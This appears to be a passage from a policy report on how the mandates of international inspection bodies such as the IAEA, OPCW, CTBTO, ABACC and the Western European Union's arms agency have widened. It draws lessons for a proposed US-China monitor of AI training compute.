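The distinction also helps reconcile two findings that conflict more sharply. Hooghe and colleagues found that dominance by one power did not predict formal widening, whereas Liu found that the shift towards AI was stronger where the most powerful member outweighed the next most powerful ones. A formal addition usually needs the consent of many governments, and a dominant state may not bother to seek it if the secretariat is already doing the work. Managers who want to change the daily work need only a budget and the dominant state's tolerance.

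An operational shift counts as mandate widening only if it lasts. Liu's climate estimate covers one year, and the decline after Trump's election shows that new work can shrink quickly. But most of the climate jobs were mid-level or senior posts on medium- or long-term contracts, so the organisations were not merely hiring a few consultants to please a donor. Work outside an organisation's main subject does not prove widening either, since its original mandate may have included that work. Liu finds that only about 60% of the IAEA's advertised work concerns energy, with much of the rest in health, agriculture and the environment, but promoting peaceful uses of nuclear technology was part of the agency's task from the beginning.

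For a compute monitor, then, a stable treaty would be weak evidence of a stable mandate. The vacancy notices would show a change earlier.

### A monitor with two rival principals

Neither study examines an organisation led by two rivals of comparable weight. Liu assigns each organisation a single major principal and leaves organisations with several to future research. Any conclusions about a monitor under the United States and China are therefore inferred from the mechanisms and not confirmed by any dataset.

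The mechanism Liu describes should be weaker if pleasing one government means offending the other. Suppose that each country pays half of a budget of $100 million, and that a new task would bring in another $10 million from Washington. If there is a probability *q* that China would respond by withdrawing its $50 million, the staff gain from the new task only if

10 > 50*q*

The risk has to be below 20%. An official in an organisation with one major principal does not have to make this calculation. A tracking service for smuggled chips, which the United States might welcome and China would resent, would not be worth the risk for the secretariat. Any attempt to add such a service formally to the mandate would fail anyway if each country had a veto.

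Rivalry between the two governments does less to keep a monitor's mandate narrow when both want the new task. Each might worry about a terrorist group or a third country training a dangerous model, and each might prefer that a neutral inspectorate investigate. Two members can agree on a wider mandate faster than a hundred could, and the states under new scrutiny might have no vote. The monitor's officials would also have both governments' support. This is probably the most likely way for a two-power monitor to widen openly, especially after an incident that frightened both governments.

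Disagreement between the two governments could also give the staff more freedom in small matters. If both governments must agree to dismiss the director or cut the budget, an official who mildly annoys one of them may be safe. Staff would then find it easier to interpret words like "training" broadly, as long as no single step was worth a quarrel. A serious quarrel would hurt the monitor more than most organisations, because an offended member could close its data centres to inspectors as well as withhold its money.

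A monitor that began with two members and a tight contract might face its strongest demands for extra tasks when it tried to become global, because countries without large training runs would want something in return for joining. In the data of Hooghe and colleagues, task-specific organisations gain members about four times as fast as general-purpose ones. In their appendix, organisations with more members covered more policies when the researchers treated scope as a count, but this did not hold in their main models.

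Liu's other finding, that work contracts when the major principal loses interest, may matter more than any of this. It concerns subjects outside an organisation's main task, so applying it to the main task goes beyond the evidence, but the incentives look similar. After ChatGPT's release, Liu classed both the United States and China as governments that had not made general multilateral cooperation on AI a priority, in China's case because it accepted governance only through the UN. If either government came to see the monitor as a predecessor's project, it could leave posts vacant, send poor data and ignore the director's requests for better instruments, all without amending the treaty. Nobody would then be checking the largest training runs, even though the written mandate would still be as narrow as its founders intended.

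## How the nuclear agency's task grew

People suggest the IAEA more often than any other model for an AI inspectorate. Wasil mentions that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has pointed to it, while Krawec notes that others often dismiss the comparison as unworkable. The agency has never had a single purpose. Its founders combined inspection with the promotion of nuclear energy, and its members have since given it other work. But it has inspected nuclear sites since 1962, so its record is long enough to show what can happen to an inspection task over time.

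### The bargain of 1957

When President Eisenhower proposed the agency to the United Nations in December 1953, its chief purpose was to reverse the arms race, according to David Fischer's *Looking back*. It was meant to draw down American and Soviet stocks of nuclear material until neither country had enough for a knock-out first strike. Fischer, who helped to negotiate the agency's Statute and then worked there for more than twenty years, writes that when the agency started in 1957, none of the four main tasks Eisenhower had in mind was likely to happen soon.

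The Statute that governments agreed on gives the IAEA two purposes. The agency must seek to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity, and ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its assistance for military ends. Inspection therefore began as a condition of aid. A country that wanted a reactor through the agency would sign a project agreement, promise to use it peacefully and admit inspectors to check.

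Even the powers first proposed for the agency met resistance, according to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. One draft would have let the agency take custody of plutonium that a country did not immediately need. Homi Bhabha, India's delegate, objected that this would allow "23 gentlemen in Vienna" to dominate every state that accepted help. India also opposed inspections that followed nuclear material from one generation to the next, because a country that had once received aid might never be free of them. France resisted checks on natural uranium, and the Soviet Union wanted an agency with fewer responsibilities and a smaller budget. The United States, Britain and Canada saved most of the inspection powers, but India secured a phrase that limited them to what was relevant to a particular project or arrangement.

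The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich argues in *Inspectors for Peace* that technical assistance was the agency's "selling point". Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues (2024) discuss the argument with her in *Roundtable Review 15-24*. Developing countries criticised inspections as great-power imperialism, and industrial countries feared that inspectors would steal commercial secrets, but both groups wanted nuclear technology or the chance to supply it. In 1957 no treaty yet obliged anyone to accept the agency's inspectors. If it had offered only inspections, it would have had little to attract either group and would probably have had fewer members.

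The link between aid and inspection soon weakened. Most countries found it simpler to buy a reactor from the manufacturer, and only two power reactors, in Mexico and Yugoslavia, came through formal agency projects. The agency also decided that sending experts, equipment and training did not count as a project, so this help did not lead to inspections. Aid therefore rarely gave the agency a right to inspect, though it could still give a country a reason to belong.

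### From single plants to whole countries

In the 1960s that right came mostly from trade. A supplier such as the United States would require inspections as a condition of sale, and the two governments would ask the agency to carry them out. The agency did not hire its first inspector until two years after its founding, and it made its first inspection in 1962, according to *Inspectors for Peace*, the Arms Control Association's review of Roehrlich's book.

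The rules for such agreements reached their lasting form in 1968 in INFCIRC/66/Rev.2, part of the agency's "information circular" series of official papers. These agreements cover only the material, plants and other items listed in them (IAEA, 2021), so a government could open one reactor to inspectors and keep another closed.

By then the United States and the Soviet Union wanted the agency to do more. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and other countries were mastering the technology. The agency calls its inspections and accounting "safeguards", and the NPT of 1968 obliges every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement (Hiroshima for Peace, *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, 2024). The standard text, INFCIRC/153, covers all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, whoever supplied it.

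This very large extension did not require an amendment to the Statute. At the 1956 conference that adopted the Statute, Thailand proposed letting the agency also apply safeguards to any of a state's nuclear activities at that state's request. Fischer thinks the United States was obviously behind the proposal. Cynical delegates doubted that any sensible government would make such a request, and a committee working late at night did not bother to decide who would pay for the inspections. The proposal became part of Article III.A.5 and later served as a legal basis for inspecting whole countries. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) still cites that article as the authority for the safeguards system.

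An amendment would have needed a two-thirds vote at the General Conference and then ratification by two-thirds of all members. It would have bound every member that stayed, including those that had voted against it. The Thai clause let each state consent separately.

The NPT does not require the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to accept safeguards. The Arms Control Association explains that all five have volunteered some civilian sites, and the agency chooses which of these to inspect. The most powerful members have therefore accepted the least inspection. A compute monitor for the United States and China would have to start with the most powerful states, so the wide acceptance of nuclear inspections is poor evidence that these two would agree to open their data centres.

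### Iraq and the search for undeclared work

INFCIRC/153 covered all of a country's nuclear material on paper, but inspectors mainly checked what the government had declared. Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted these inspections while it ran a secret weapons programme. The agency discovered how much it had missed only in 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War. Roehrlich argues that officials had known about this weakness and that member governments had lacked the will to correct it.

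The remedy was the Additional Protocol of 1997 (INFCIRC/540), which a state adds to its existing agreement. The state declares more of its nuclear-related activities and gives inspectors "complementary access" to more places to look for undeclared work. If the agency finds no sign of any, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all of the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. Without the protocol, it can normally vouch only for the declared material.

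| Reach of inspection | What prompted it | Instrument | States that have accepted it | Who stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named plants and materials | Sales of reactors and fuel | INFCIRC/66/Rev.2 | India, Israel and Pakistan still rely on it | Most other states now have wider agreements |
| All peaceful nuclear material in a country | Fear of more nuclear powers; the NPT | INFCIRC/153 | 183 | India, Israel, Pakistan; the five nuclear powers make voluntary offers |
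| Undeclared activities as well | Iraq's secret programme | INFCIRC/540 | 144 | 47 states with safeguards agreements, including Iran, Israel, Pakistan and Algeria |

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with some kind of safeguards agreement as of 30 June 2025. Excluding the five nuclear powers and the three states with agreements for named items leaves 183, of which 138 also have an additional protocol. Guinea and Somalia brought both an agreement and a protocol into force in 2026, according to the EU diplomatic service's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). At the end of 2024, Guinea, Somalia, Equatorial Guinea and South Sudan were the only non-nuclear-armed states with no agreement, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols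 with the IAEA*.

After a state signs the protocol, the agency must still evaluate that state before drawing the broader conclusion. According to its report on 2025, the agency had drawn this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol. Nearly thirty years after the protocol appeared, the agency can therefore give full assurance about roughly two in five of the countries with comprehensive agreements.

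Some governments have long delayed adopting the additional protocol. Algeria obtained the Board's approval for its protocol in 2004 and signed it in 2018, but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024, as the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) shows. Iran signed in December 2003 and applied the protocol voluntarily for a time. Others object on principle, and Hiroshima for Peace records their argument that countries without nuclear weapons should not have to accept further duties while the nuclear powers fail to disarm. Russia supports wider use of the protocol but opposes making it compulsory.

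The nuclear powers' protocols are less demanding. The American one contains a national security exemption, but the British and French ones do not, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2021).

A concession to states with very little nuclear material left another gap. They could sign a small quantities protocol, whose original text suspended both the requirement to submit an initial report on that material and the agency's right to verify it. The Board revised the text in 2005, but each state had to agree to the change. Thirteen still had the old version in mid-2025, and the agency could not draw a conclusion about them. A compute monitor that exempted countries with few chips could have the same trouble withdrawing the exemption if it later lowered its threshold.

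The agency has found it easier to change its methods. It now estimates how long a country would need to obtain material for a bomb by each possible route, such as diverting declared plutonium or building a secret enrichment plant. It classes a route as near-term if it would take two years or less, medium-term if two to five years, and long-term if more than five. Inspectors put more effort into the shorter routes and the more sensitive materials. By mid-2025 the agency had applied the latest version of this procedure to 45 states. It maintains that the procedure does not change their rights or obligations.

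This was an adjustment. The move to assessing whole countries and the Additional Protocol went further because they gave inspectors new rights, but inspectors were still checking whether a state was using nuclear material for weapons. By that measure, the safeguards mandate became stronger without taking on a new task. Even so, many states took longer to accept the stronger safeguards than members have sometimes taken to approve a new task.

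### The tasks that members added

Fischer noticed that during the agency's first forty years, governments with advanced nuclear industries kept it at a distance when nuclear energy was doing well and let it do more when something went badly wrong. This pattern fits the growth of safeguards after Iraq and most of the agency's work outside safeguards.

Nuclear safety is the oldest example of this growth. The agency's Statute had always allowed it to set safety standards, but governments considered reactor safety a national matter. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986 they gave the agency a larger role, and an international Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994. Toshihiro Higuchi, a historian in the roundtable by Rentetzi and colleagues, doubts that much changed, because few states would submit their power programmes to the agency's review. Both accounts are plausible, since the agency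 took on more safety work but gained little authority over reactors.

The agency's mandate widened more clearly in nuclear security, the protection of plants and material from theft or attack. The Statute mentions protection against theft and sabotage only for material in the agency's own possession. The collapse of the Soviet Union raised fears of a black market in nuclear material. The agency then expanded its security work in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the exposure in 2003 of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's smuggling network.

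Governments also found uses for the agency that the Statute had seemed to exclude. Military nuclear activities were outside the agency's scope, but in the 1990s members accepted that it could examine the risks from naval waste dumped in the Arctic, check the safety of former test sites and verify material from dismantled weapons.

The agency was already inspecting Iran under the NPT when the 2015 nuclear deal gave it the further task of checking limits that only Iran had accepted. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still listed this monitoring as a separate item of that year's work, shortly before war stopped all verification in the country. The extra task depended on a bargain among a few governments, whereas Iran's older NPT agreement did not and remains legally in force, although Iran is not complying with it.

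The agency has taken on unplanned work in Ukraine. Russian forces occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in March 2022, and a fourteen-member IAEA team set out for it that August. Margaret Doane, a deputy director general, said in an interview with Rentetzi that the agency had never before had inspectors at power plants for long periods. Their reports cover the plant's safety and security during the war, not whether Ukraine is diverting uranium. The agency also continued its ordinary inspections. It reached a safeguards conclusion for Ukraine for 2025, but not the broader conclusion, because the war kept it from verifying some declared material.

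In 1956, before the IAEA opened, the United Nations set up a separate scientific committee for a related task, studying the health effects of radiation. The immediate concern was fallout from bomb tests, and Western governments did not think the IAEA should deal with the consequences of military activities. The committee later became the official authority on radiation from peaceful sources as well.

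### Whether other work crowded out inspection

The Statute gives inspection some protection in the budget. It requires all members to share the cost of inspection, whereas technical aid relies mainly on voluntary contributions. If a donor pays for a new cancer clinic, the money does not come out of the inspectors' budget. Safety and security staff compete more directly with inspectors for funds, because the Statute also requires members to share general staff costs.

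The voting rules limit how fast the compulsory budget can grow. The Board of Governors must approve it by a two-thirds majority, so if all 35 members vote, twelve can block it. From the 1970s, many developing countries acted together to resist stronger safeguards while demanding more access to nuclear technology. Such a group can refuse to support a larger inspection budget unless it gets more aid.

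Inspection requires many staff. A task force in the 1950s concluded that monitoring one medium-sized chemical plant, presumably one for reprocessing spent fuel, would take 40 full-time inspectors. As nuclear power spread in the 1970s and 1980s, the agency had to expand its safeguards staff and budget. The IAEA reports that in 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 190 states. That is an average of a little over two per location, though sensitive plants receive many more than a site with a few grams of material.

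Resources for safeguards are tight, and the agency introduced its new method of planning inspections on the understanding that safeguards would stay within the department's existing resources. For almost all the states concerned, the expected number of field activities stayed the same or fell. This is consistent with both greater efficiency and a department that cannot expect more money, but it is not a sign that safety, security or aid has displaced inspection.

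The agency's worst failures also had causes other than its budget. With a larger budget but the same powers, it would only have sent more inspectors to the sites Iraq had declared. In Iran, the obstacle since 2025 has been inspectors' access to sites.

### Did breadth help the inspectors?

In the agency's first decade, there was little to inspect, and members did not agree that inspection was necessary. Technical assistance gave the staff work and gave governments a reason to keep sending delegates and money. When the United States and the Soviet Union needed an organisation to verify the NPT in 1968, they could use one that already had laboratories, a working Board and a good scientific reputation. A body founded in 1957 only to inspect might not have lasted until it was needed.

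Roehrlich extends the argument to later decades. She argues that the agency has to offer tangible benefits to keep states in the safeguards system, and that its civilian work let diplomats and scientists from hostile countries meet. She thinks that spreading nuclear technology while trying to contain it, which seems to be the agency's greatest weakness, contributed to its success.

Akira Kurosaki, another reviewer of Roehrlich's book, is not fully convinced. He points out that the book does not establish how worried the agency's leaders were about its survival, or whether the agency would have lost its importance if it had restricted access to nuclear technology. Roehrlich answers that the second question is mostly academic, since the Statute requires both sharing and control. She agrees that she measured how the agency kept its legitimacy, not how many bombs it prevented. Political scientists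 who have tried to measure the latter disagree with one another.

The opposing argument is that outside pressure created the inspection system and the agency's other work often hindered it. In the 1960s suppliers demanded inspections before they would sell a reactor, and after 1970 the NPT made inspections a legal duty. Neither pressure came from the agency's aid programme, and the next big advance came after the shock of discovering Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

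Aid had helped to attract a broad membership, and members brought their political disputes into the agency. They voted South Africa off the Board in 1977 because of apartheid. In 1982, after Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor, the General Conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials, and the United States, the largest donor, temporarily boycotted the agency. Promoting nuclear power also damaged the agency's credibility. When it tried to reassure the public after Chernobyl, critics accused it of favouring the nuclear industry. Peaceful assistance could also help a weapons programme. In 1974, India made a nuclear device with a Canadian reactor and American heavy water. That help came from the two governments, but the agency existed to encourage such exchanges.

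The two readings fit different periods. Aid probably mattered most before 1970, when joining was a choice and inspection had few supporters. It mattered less once the NPT and the suppliers required inspection. The treaty also promised its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, so states were still rewarded, but much of the reward now came from outside the agency.

If countries without large training runs needed an incentive to join a compute monitor, chip suppliers or a separate fund could provide it, as reactor suppliers did in the 1960s. The nuclear record does not show that the monitor's inspectors would have to provide it.

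## Chemical, test-ban and regional bodies

Governments gave the IAEA two purposes from the start, so its history is only indirect evidence of how single-purpose bodies fare. Four other organisations are closer examples. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies the worldwide ban on those weapons, and the test-ban organisation in Vienna monitors for nuclear explosions. A joint agency of Brazil and Argentina accounts for the two countries' nuclear material. A now-defunct West European agency counted its members' weapons.

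### The chemical weapons inspectors and the question of blame

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance in 193 member states. Its inspectors oversee the destruction of stockpiles and weapons factories, make routine visits and investigate reports of use. The OPCW also supports peaceful uses of chemistry, so it has never been strictly single-purpose, but verification has been its main task from the start.

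The civil war in Syria exposed a gap in that task. UN News' *Global chemical weapons watchdog adds new powers to assign blame, following attacks* (2018) reports that until June 2018 the OPCW could determine whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who had used them. A gas attack in a civil war has several possible culprits, while the owner of a hidden weapons factory is usually obvious.

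The UN Security Council first gave the question of blame to a separate body, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which it created in August 2015 with Russian and American support. The UN and the OPCW ran the mechanism together. It attributed some attacks to the Syrian government, Russia's ally. Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* reports that Russia then rejected the findings and demanded substantial reforms before the mechanism could continue.

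Russia vetoed the renewal of the mechanism three times in less than four weeks. Bolivia also voted against renewal the first time, on 24 October 2017, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate* reports that the Council rejected an American draft and a rival Bolivian one on 16 November. Japan then proposed a thirty-day extension, during which the Secretary-General would suggest changes to the mechanism's structure and methods. Twelve members voted in favour, but Russia vetoed this proposal too, according to the United Nations summary of that meeting. The mandate expired at midnight on 17 November.

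| Date | Forum | Proposal | For–against–abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2017 | Security Council | Renew the joint mechanism | 11–2–2 | Vetoed |
| 16 November 2017 | Security Council | Renew it, American draft | 11–2–2 | Vetoed |
| 17 November 2017 | Security Council | Extend it by 30 days | 12–2–1 | Vetoed |
| 27 June 2018 | OPCW members | Let the OPCW name perpetrators | 82–24–26 | Adopted |
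| 21 April 2021 | OPCW members | Suspend some of Syria's rights | 87–15–34 | Adopted |

The joint mechanism performed its single task for 27 months. It closed because it needed the Council's consent to continue, and Russia, a permanent member whose ally it had blamed, vetoed its renewal. In 2024, Russia also vetoed the renewal of the UN's expert panel on North Korea.

Britain took the question to a forum without vetoes, a special session of the OPCW's members in The Hague. The members were so divided that even the agenda went to a vote, and it passed with 98 in favour (OPCW, 2018). According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, 30 other countries backed the British draft and the members defeated five amendments to it. Burundi withdrew a competing draft after the British one passed.

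The decision to give the OPCW its most disputed power needed a two-thirds majority, as al-bab's *Syria chemical attacks* (2018) explains. Only votes for and against counted, so the 82 in favour were 77% of the total. If abstentions had counted, the share would have been 62% and the proposal would have failed. The votes in favour came from about 42% of the OPCW's 193 members.

OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) allowed the organisation's staff to identify the perpetrators in Syria wherever the fact-finding mission had concluded that a chemical weapons attack was certain or likely. According to Diplomat Magazine, the decision was also meant to help with "universal attribution" of chemical attacks beyond Syria, and it required the staff to preserve information and share it with UN investigators. OPCW members did not change enforcement, and in the preamble they acknowledged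 the Security Council's primary responsibility for international peace.

Syria's ambassador, Al-Sabbagh (2018), in *Explanation of Vote*, objected that nothing in the Convention supported the decision. Russia's delegate, Kalamanov (2018), in *On the Results of the Vote on the British Draft Decision*, called it unacceptable to politicise and divide the organisation. The Russian Embassy in Nepal (2018), in *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions*, added the narrower complaint that the OPCW had no right to evaluate the work of a joint mechanism it had neither created nor supervised.

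A reasonable answer to the legal objection is that the Convention bans the use of chemical weapons, so identifying which member used them is a way of checking compliance. This argument is stronger for a government's forces than for a rebel group, which is not a party to the Convention. Even if the argument is accepted, the mandate still widened, because the staff took on lasting work that they previously had no power to do.

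The change could pass over such strong objections because its supporters presented it as a decision under the Convention's existing text, which required only two-thirds of the votes. A formal amendment fails if a single member votes against it, so either Russia or Syria could have blocked one.

The head of the OPCW, Ahmet Üzümcü, told the session that no mechanism existed to hold the users of chemical weapons to account. Staff may therefore have encouraged the change, but they did not need it to keep their jobs, because the destruction of declared stockpiles would continue for another five years. The attacks and the Russian vetoes explain the timing better. The case is a closer fit for the theory that governments widen mandates after a shock than for the theory that officials look for new work when the old work runs out.

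The change destroyed much of the OPCW's remaining consensus. In November 2018 Russia and China tried to obstruct the new investigation team, but other members outvoted them. *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that members approved funds for the team but that the review conference held the same month could not agree on a final document.

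In April 2020 the new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks, and a year later the members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation. This was their first use of the sanctions provision in the Convention's 24-year history, according to The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological disarmament. Russia remained a member throughout, and inspectors kept verifying the destruction of declared stockpiles until none were left.

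The United States destroyed the last declared chemical weapons stockpile in July 2023, which ended the OPCW's best-known job. The Convention also requires the OPCW to check that chemical companies do not make weapons, and that job has no end date. The OPCW opened a new centre for laboratory work, research and training near The Hague the same year. Since then, its staff have found undeclared munitions in Syria, followed up accusations about Ukraine and Sudan, and stayed ready to carry out a challenge inspection, which no state has yet requested.

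None of this has required another mandate, but the OPCW's work has changed. A government that has declared a stockpile usually wants inspectors to certify that it is gone, whereas one accused of hiding or using weapons may want to keep inspectors away. A growing share of the OPCW's work is therefore likely to provoke disputes like the one that divided its members in 2018.

A compute monitor could face a similar problem quite soon. Its inspectors might establish that a data centre with customers from several countries had hosted a training run above the threshold, but not which customer had ordered it. Member governments would want to know. If the treaty covered only the size of runs, they would have to decide whether identifying the customer was part of checking compliance or a new task. A monitor with two members could not take on a new task unless both agreed. In a larger organisation with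 the OPCW's voting rule, other members could outvote the United States or China, but the outvoted country could then close its data centres to inspectors.

### The test-ban network and the tsunami

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions, but it takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Neither the United States nor China had done so when Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. A Preparatory Commission has run the test-ban organisation (CTBTO) provisionally since 1996.

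The organisation's main work is running the International Monitoring System, which will have 337 facilities once complete, according to CTBTO's *Tsunami Early Warning*. Its stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The system detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017. On-site inspections can take place only once the treaty is in force.

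Under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, members undertake to exchange seismological data for a narrow purpose, "to assist in the verification of compliance with this Treaty". The same stations also record earthquakes, which analysts have to distinguish from explosions.

On 26 December 2004 an earthquake off Sumatra caused a tsunami that killed more than 200,000 people around the Indian Ocean. The test-ban monitoring network detected the earthquake, but the organisation had no arrangement for sharing the data with anyone who could issue a warning, as NTI's *Nuclear Testing* explains.

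A little physics shows what early data could have been worth. In deep water a tsunami travels at a speed of about

√(*gd*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, and *d* is the depth of the water. At 4,000 metres this is about 200 metres a second, or just over 700 kilometres an hour. The fastest seismic waves travel through rock at roughly 8 kilometres a second. A station 1,000 kilometres from the earthquake can therefore register it after about two minutes, while the tsunami takes more than 80 minutes to cover the same distance. A warning centre can use that interval only if it receives the data almost immediately.

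After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, the CTBTO Preparatory Commission decided to make its data available for tsunami warning. Roblin and Kalinowski (2015), in *Transmission of Raw Waveform Data*, call this the most widespread and best-publicised civil use of a network that exists primarily for verification. The Commission signs a separate agreement with each national tsunami centre, then sends it data from seismic and underwater stations in near real time. A total of 164 stations contribute. By February 2024, when Venezuela joined, 21 centres in 20 countries had such agreements, according to CTBTO figures. All 20 countries had signed the test-ban treaty.

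Scientists can also apply for data. They have used it to study whales, meteors, the climate and the movement of the atmosphere. The stations that detect radioactive particles can help track fallout from a nuclear accident. CTBTO's *Civil and Scientific Applications* describes these uses as "beyond its core purpose".

The treaty's verification task has not changed, but supplying data to the tsunami centres has become a lasting part of the organisation's work. Its members have therefore widened its mandate in practice by a decision, without amending the treaty. The change appears to have added very little burden, because the stations already existed and the national centres that receive the data decide whether to evacuate a coast.

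No member loses anything when another country receives a tsunami warning. The warnings give governments with little interest in nuclear testing a practical reason to support the monitoring network, which helps the test-ban organisation because its treaty has still not taken effect after three decades. This incentive is plausible, but its size is hard to judge because most of the evidence comes from the organisation's own publicity.

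A compute monitor's data would have few equally harmless uses. Regional totals of data-centre electricity use might help grid operators while revealing little about any one laboratory. But a list of chip locations could help enforce export controls, which would give a member a reason to stop supplying the data.

The test-ban organisation also shows that governments can build and run a monitoring system before its treaty is in force. A compute monitor could start this way, with voluntary declarations and instruments. But this approach has a serious limitation, since the organisation has been able to detect explosions for decades without gaining the right to inspect the sites.

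### Two neighbours with one agency

Brazil and Argentina developed nuclear technology outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each worried about the other's intentions. Relations improved during the 1980s, and their presidents, José Sarney and Raúl Alfonsín, met near the Iguaçu Falls in 1985. In November 1990 the two governments announced a common system to account for nuclear materials and began inspecting each other, according to the timeline in Nuclear Engineering International.

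Brazil and Argentina soon handed the inspections to a joint body, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). NTI dates ABACC to the Guadalajara agreement of 18 July 1991, in which both countries also renounced nuclear explosive devices. ABACC sends each country's inspectors to the other's facilities.

The IAEA joined the arrangement within months. IAEA's *Agreement of 13 December 1991* (1994) is a safeguards agreement between the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA, under which the IAEA also checks all their nuclear material. Neither country therefore has to rely on the bilateral agency alone.

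After 35 years, ABACC still describes its task as administering the common accounting system through inspections and other checks. The most important change came in June 2011, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates its members' nuclear export controls, agreed to accept such regional arrangements as an interim alternative to the IAEA's Additional Protocol for sales of the most sensitive technology. This made ABACC's checks more valuable to Argentina and Brazil without requiring its inspectors to do anything new.

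ABACC is the nearest precedent for a compute monitor run by two rivals, and it shows that such a joint secretariat can last. Its two-party design probably helped. Neither country can give it a new task without the other's consent, and any new duty one proposes for its neighbour's plants would normally also apply to its own. There are also no other members asking for aid in return for joining.

The inspectors' task has been easy to keep fixed because uranium and plutonium have the same relevant properties as in 1991, and inspectors can still check whether the declared amount is present. The members of a body monitoring compute would have to revise their threshold repeatedly, and each revision would be an opportunity to renegotiate the agreement.

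ABACC's stability is weaker evidence for its design than it first appears. In the data of Hooghe and colleagues, task-specific organisations add an average of 0.022 policy areas a year. If additions arrived at that steady rate, the chance of adding none in 35 years would be

*e*^(−0.022 × 35) ≈ 0.46

Nearly half of ordinary task-specific organisations would therefore do as well. From one agency, we also cannot separate the effect of its design from the effect of its members' friendly relations.

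Argentina and Brazil had begun to reconcile before they created ABACC. Their presidents had met six years earlier, and the countries had started inspecting each other before they delegated the work to the agency. ABACC may have strengthened the reconciliation. It also gave both governments an answer to outsiders who wanted more control over their nuclear programmes, so each had a reason to keep it besides reassurance about its neighbour.

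The United States and China have not gone through the first part of that sequence, so they have no mutual inspections of training compute to hand over to an agency. Nor would a global inspectorate support such an agency. One part of the example may still appeal to both governments, which could prefer a small body they controlled to a larger one they did not.

### The agency that counted Western Europe's arms

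In 1954, France and its neighbours had to accept that West Germany would rearm. They joined Britain, Italy and West Germany in the Western European Union (WEU), a seven-country defence organisation, and gave it an Agency for the Control of Armaments. The protocol that created the agency came into force on 6 May 1955.

*Protocols to the Treaty signed at Brussels on March 17, 1948* (UK Foreign Office, 1955) gave the agency two tasks. It had to check that West Germany was keeping its promise not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons, or certain other weapons, including long-range missiles, large warships and strategic bombers. It also had to check every member's stocks of tanks, guided missiles, guns of more than 90 millimetres and other listed weapons on the European mainland.

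The drafters set close limits on the agency's work. It could operate only on the mainland of Europe, so Britain's own territory was exempt. It could inspect weapons and components but not the processes for making them, and it could not inspect civilian products. NATO inspected the forces under its own command. Only a unanimous decision of the WEU Council, where all the members sat, could change the list of controlled weapons. The Director served a single five-year term and could not be reappointed, which removed one reason to please governments.

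On paper, the agency's powers within those limits were strong. Inspectors had "free access on demand" to plants and depots and were to visit at irregular intervals. If they reported a violation, the Council would decide by majority vote, so the accused government could not veto the result.

The governments never gave the agency everything it needed to use these powers. The protocol required legal protection for private companies, and in December 1957 the members signed a convention to provide it. Two years later none had ratified it. In a British parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1959), Vice-Admiral Hughes Hallett explained that inspectors could therefore visit factories only by agreement with the governments and companies concerned. Inspectors thus had to give notice, although the protocol envisaged irregular tests.

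Nuclear weapons caused a deeper dispute. Under the protocols, once a member with the right to make them had begun "effective production" on the mainland, the Council would set its permitted stocks by majority vote. Hughes Hallett pointed out that nobody had defined effective production, so in practice a government could decide when the checks began. A compute treaty would have the same weakness if monitoring started only when a developer declared that its experiments had become a training run.

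France was developing its own bomb and did not want the agency to prepare for the day it had one. According to the archive summaries in CVCE's *Armaments control*, France opposed hiring a nuclear expert in 1959, although every other delegation was in favour. The protocol made the Director responsible for selecting staff, and the Council normally decided questions from the agency by simple majority. But Hughes Hallett had heard that some governments did not think the majority rule applied to staffing. In its report for 1967, the agency still said that it had no nuclear expert and had been unable to check any nuclear weapons.

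Britain also used the limits, arguing in 1962 that its nuclear stores on the mainland belonged to the NATO system and were therefore closed to the agency. France left some Mirage aircraft out of its declarations, and in 1975 it refused to show inspectors the Pluton missile. The historian Raflik finds in *Arms control* that the two countries most concerned about German rearmament caused more trouble for the inspectors than West Germany did.

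The agency nevertheless did useful work with about 20 experts. It compared each government's yearly declarations with NATO data and sent groups of three to check depots, factories and military units. It could not do the nuclear part of its job, but Raflik concludes that it succeeded in restoring trust between France and West Germany. This was its founders' main political aim.

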